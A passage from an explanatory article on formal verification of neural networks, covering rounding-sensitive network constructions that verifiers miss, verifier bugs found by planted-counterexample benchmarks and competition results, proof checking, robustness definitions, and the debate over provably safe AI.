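Their hardest network adds 1 to a sum 512 times, then adds a very large number (2²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic) and subtracts it again. The exact answer is 512, and a computer that adds in the listed order gets it. If the computer starts by adding 2²⁴, rounding removes every 1 and the answer is 0. A verifier that follows the listed order encounters no rounding and concludes that 512 is the only possible result.

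Szász and colleagues tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers, and all of them missed this backdoor and the one that reacts to precision. None of the eight computing set-ups they tried triggered the hardest backdoor, but a sound verifier would still have to allow for it. They prove that interval bounds cover the rounded result if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding rules and order of additions as the deployed network. Matching the order is difficult on hardware where it varies from run to run, and they suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

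Exhaustive checking avoids the problem of rounding error if the tester runs the deployed code. Another remedy from Jia and Rinard is to restrict weights and neuron values to multiples of fixed steps. Suppose every exact result is a multiple of 0.05 and the rounding error is never above 0.01. A computed value of 1.257 must then come from an exact result of 1.25, so rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error.

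Software verifiers can also analyse the program that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight such tools on 912 tasks. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, and ran out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC gave 371 correct answers in one setting but also reported 121 violations that did not exist.

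### Borderline counterexamples in the competition

The organisers of the verification competition face the same problem when they check counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted inputs as counterexamples even if they broke the property only when a small tolerance was allowed. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct. For example, "y < 2.00005" is true for the two-neuron network on the square, but with a tolerance of 0.0001 the input (1, 0), where y = 2, would have counted as a counterexample.

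In 2026 the organisers required the input to lie exactly in the input set. They ran each network with one fixed version of the software and checked the output with no tolerance. If the output broke the property only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but the organisers did not use its answer to penalise tools that had answered "holds".

Borderline cases remain because the organisers' own run also rounds numbers. An input extremely close to the limit may violate the property on their machine and satisfy it on another. Using the same software each time makes the verdict repeatable, but the verdict can still depend on the computer.

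### Bugs in verifiers

A verifier whose method is sound can still report invalid proofs if its software has errors. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark, but the organisers later found these results unsound because of a problem with an external solver. The ordinary scoring had not exposed the problem because no tool had found a counterexample on that benchmark.

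In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built networks with known counterexamples hidden from verifiers. They trained each network to misclassify a few chosen inputs by a tiny margin and to resist attacks everywhere else. They then attacked the trained networks from up to 1,000 random starts, with 5,000 steps each, and kept only the counterexamples that these attacks missed. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. They also included similar problems without planted counterexamples, so that verifier developers could not assume every property was false.

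Three established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou, reported proofs of some of the false properties. The errors in the first two came from a shared software library that mishandled average pooling, which replaces each block of numbers with its average. The library treated the blocks as if they never overlapped or left gaps, so it gave invalid bounds without warning when they did. Its developers fixed the error after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown.

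Kaulen and colleagues note that every SoundnessBench problem in the 2025 competition had a counterexample, so any claimed proof pointed to a bug. Like a test set for a network, the benchmark can reveal mistakes but cannot rule them out, and a verifier that claims no proofs on the 206 problems may still have bugs.

Wrong answers still occur. The table gives the number that Ladner and colleagues recorded in the main track of the 2026 competition.

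| Tool | Wrong results or missing counterexamples | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

The other five tools had none. Agate is an early version by a single developer, who reports that a last-minute bug made it write invalid counterexamples, so its 955 are not 955 false proofs. But the table may miss false proofs that no tool's counterexample exposed.

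### Proofs that a small program can check

Verifiers are large programs built for speed, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes proving a mature one correct as close to infeasible. A verifier can instead output a proof of each result for a much simpler program to check. Users then have to trust only the checker.

The proof of y < 2.5 for the two-neuron network shows what the checker does. When both neurons are on, y = 2·x1, so a counterexample would need 2·x1 ≥ 2.5. The proof for this case multiplies the known inequality x1 ≤ 1 by 2 to get 2·x1 ≤ 2, which contradicts 2·x1 ≥ 2.5. The checker can confirm this using only multiplication and addition, regardless of how the verifier found the multiplier.

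*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the full proof as a tree. Each branching point records a split, and each end point holds the multipliers for one case. The checker verifies every end point and confirms that the splits cover every case.

These trees can become very large. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), the size of a Marabou proof depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The checker can also be unreliable. Marabou's built-in checker itself uses rounded arithmetic, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). Researchers have since built a checker and proved it correct.

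The competition's organisers say their long-term goal is to require such proofs for every "holds" answer. This would expose most bugs in verifiers, including those written with AI tools. The proofs would still describe a network that computes with exact numbers, so they would not account for rounding when the network runs.

### Proofs around known pictures

A local robustness proof covers only the ball around one chosen picture. For a 32 × 32 colour picture and ε = 8/255, the ball spans at most 16/255 of the range of each of the 3,072 colour values, so it fills at most (16/255)³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁴, of the space of all such pictures. Proofs for 10,000 pictures would cover at most about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁰ of the space. Counting 8-bit pictures instead of measuring volume gives at most about 10⁻³⁶¹⁸ for one ball.

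This comparison is unfair in one respect, because nearly all of the space consists of images of static, where nobody needs a guarantee. The share of realistic photographs that the balls cover would be a better measure, but nobody can calculate it because there is no formal description of that set. The share is probably tiny too, since a new photograph lies outside a ball if even one of its colour values differs by more than eight levels from those of the image at its centre. A second photograph of the same cat from a slightly different angle would usually lie outside the ball around the first.

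Local proofs support a statistical claim about new pictures. For one network in the competition report, the verifier proved 35.49% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures robust at ε = 8/255. If those pictures are a random sample from some source, Hoeffding's inequality implies, with 95% confidence, that the verifier could prove between about 34% and 37% of new pictures from that source robust. An operator could also run the verifier on each new picture. A successful proof would show that small changes cannot alter the answer, but not that the answer is right. Each run can take seconds or minutes.

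*Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues, 2024) shows the limits of such a proof in practice. The team trained a network to steer a small robot car along a track of Lego road plates. They had 385 camera pictures, each labelled with the centre of the track. To make verification easier, they shrank the pictures to 112 × 112 greyscale pixels and used a network with about 234,000 weights.

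The researchers wanted guarantees about staying on the track, but they had no formal way to describe every picture that shows a track. They tried to prove a local property instead: if no pixel of a given picture changes by more than ε, the predicted centre moves by at most a set distance. One verifier gave an inconclusive answer, and three others stopped with errors or did not support the network. A fifth returned bounds that were almost useless. In a picture 112 pixels wide, it placed the horizontal position of the centre between 9 and 107 for ε = 0.001, and between 1 and 112, the full width, for ε = 0.01.

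Bukhari and colleagues conclude that verification in practice is usually limited to points in the available data, so there is a "lack of real guarantees for unseen data". The software problems they had in 2024 may have eased since then, but the difficulty of describing the input set doesn't depend on the tools.

### Claims about all inputs

Global robustness covers every pair of similar inputs, so it doesn't depend on which pictures are chosen. In its simplest form, no classifier that uses more than one class can satisfy it, because two inputs on opposite sides of a boundary between classes get different answers however close they are.

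Researchers therefore allow the network to have low confidence near the boundary. They convert its scores into percentages that add up to 100% and treat the highest as its confidence. Under an earlier definition, no small change to the input may turn a high-confidence answer into a different one. Athavale and colleagues, whose method tracks the difference between two runs, found this too strict. Their version requires two similar inputs to get the same answer only if both answers have high confidence.

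Suppose the confidence threshold is 90%. A network that calls one picture a cat with 91% confidence and a similar picture a dog with 55% confidence violates the earlier definition but satisfies the newer, weaker one. The weaker definition makes sense if a person reviews every low-confidence answer.

Besides the 500-neuron networks, their method handled networks with six layers of 50 neurons and networks with up to 561 inputs. The tests included networks for two real uses, classifying particles at CERN and recognising human activity from wearable devices. All these networks are much smaller than the image classifiers for which verifiers can prove local robustness.

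Global robustness also does not imply accuracy. A network that labels every input "cat" with 99% confidence satisfies both definitions. The property guarantees only that confident answers are stable, so developers still need test data or a specification of the task to find out whether those answers are right.

### From the network to the world

A correct proof about every input can leave out what matters, because a network is only one part of a system. The aircraft networks' individual advisories satisfied many properties, but the networks still steered simulated aircraft into collisions.

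One competition benchmark deals with this by including a model of the world in the proof. For nine control tasks, Ladner and colleagues describe networks that combine the controller, the equations for how the system moves, and a safety certificate, which is a network that marks some states as safe. A verifier has to prove, for every state within the allowed bounds, that marked states obey the safety rules and that the system always moves from a marked state to another marked state. Together, these properties imply that a system that starts in a marked state stays safe forever, although the proof covers only a single step.

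The conclusion holds only for the equations in the model. If they omit worn brakes or gusts of wind, a real vehicle affected by either can leave the marked states.

Proofs about ordinary software depend on models too, but the models are much better. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, describes a project with the startup Theorem in which Anthropic's Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that programs do not crash. The proofs cover the compiled code, so users don't have to trust the compiler that produced it. They still have to trust the models of the processor and the operating system, and the program that checks the proofs.

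Keles argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which properties someone has proved. People don't need to review the proofs, but they do need to review the definitions, because a mistake there can make a proof worthless. Definitions get harder to write for software closer to the user. Mathematics can describe a database's simple interface, but no formula defines when a user interface is right. Recognising a cat or giving good medical advice is at least as hard to define.

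Researchers disagree about whether AI systems can ever have guarantees like those for software. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that they can. They propose three components: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within the model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm instead of an absolute statement.

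Tegmark and Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that advanced AI would make this practical. An AI system can search for a proof that no person could find, and a simple program can check it, so people don't need to trust the AI. They also suggest using AI to turn what a network has learned into ordinary code, which is easier to reason about than weights.

Dickson replied to proposals of this kind in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the world only as far as those symbols model the world accurately. For the most serious risks, such as whether a new DNA sequence could harm people, no model is detailed enough, and nobody could measure the state of the world precisely enough to use one. Dickson expects AI to do little about this in the near term, because the problem is a lack of knowledge about the physical world,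 not an inability to prove theorems.

The rapid growth of AI-written proofs strengthens part of Tegmark and Omohundro's case, since labour is no longer the main obstacle to many software proofs. It does not answer Dickson's objection, because the software projects succeeded where good models already existed. The hardness results for networks also still apply, since some true properties may have no short proof for an AI system to find.

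Engineers can sometimes get a strong guarantee without analysing the network. If ordinary code sits between the network and a motor and blocks every speed above a limit, a proof about that code holds whatever the network returns. This works when a simple rule can recognise the dangerous outputs. There is no such rule for a language model's advice to a patient, and whether that advice causes harm depends on facts about the patient that the program may never receive.
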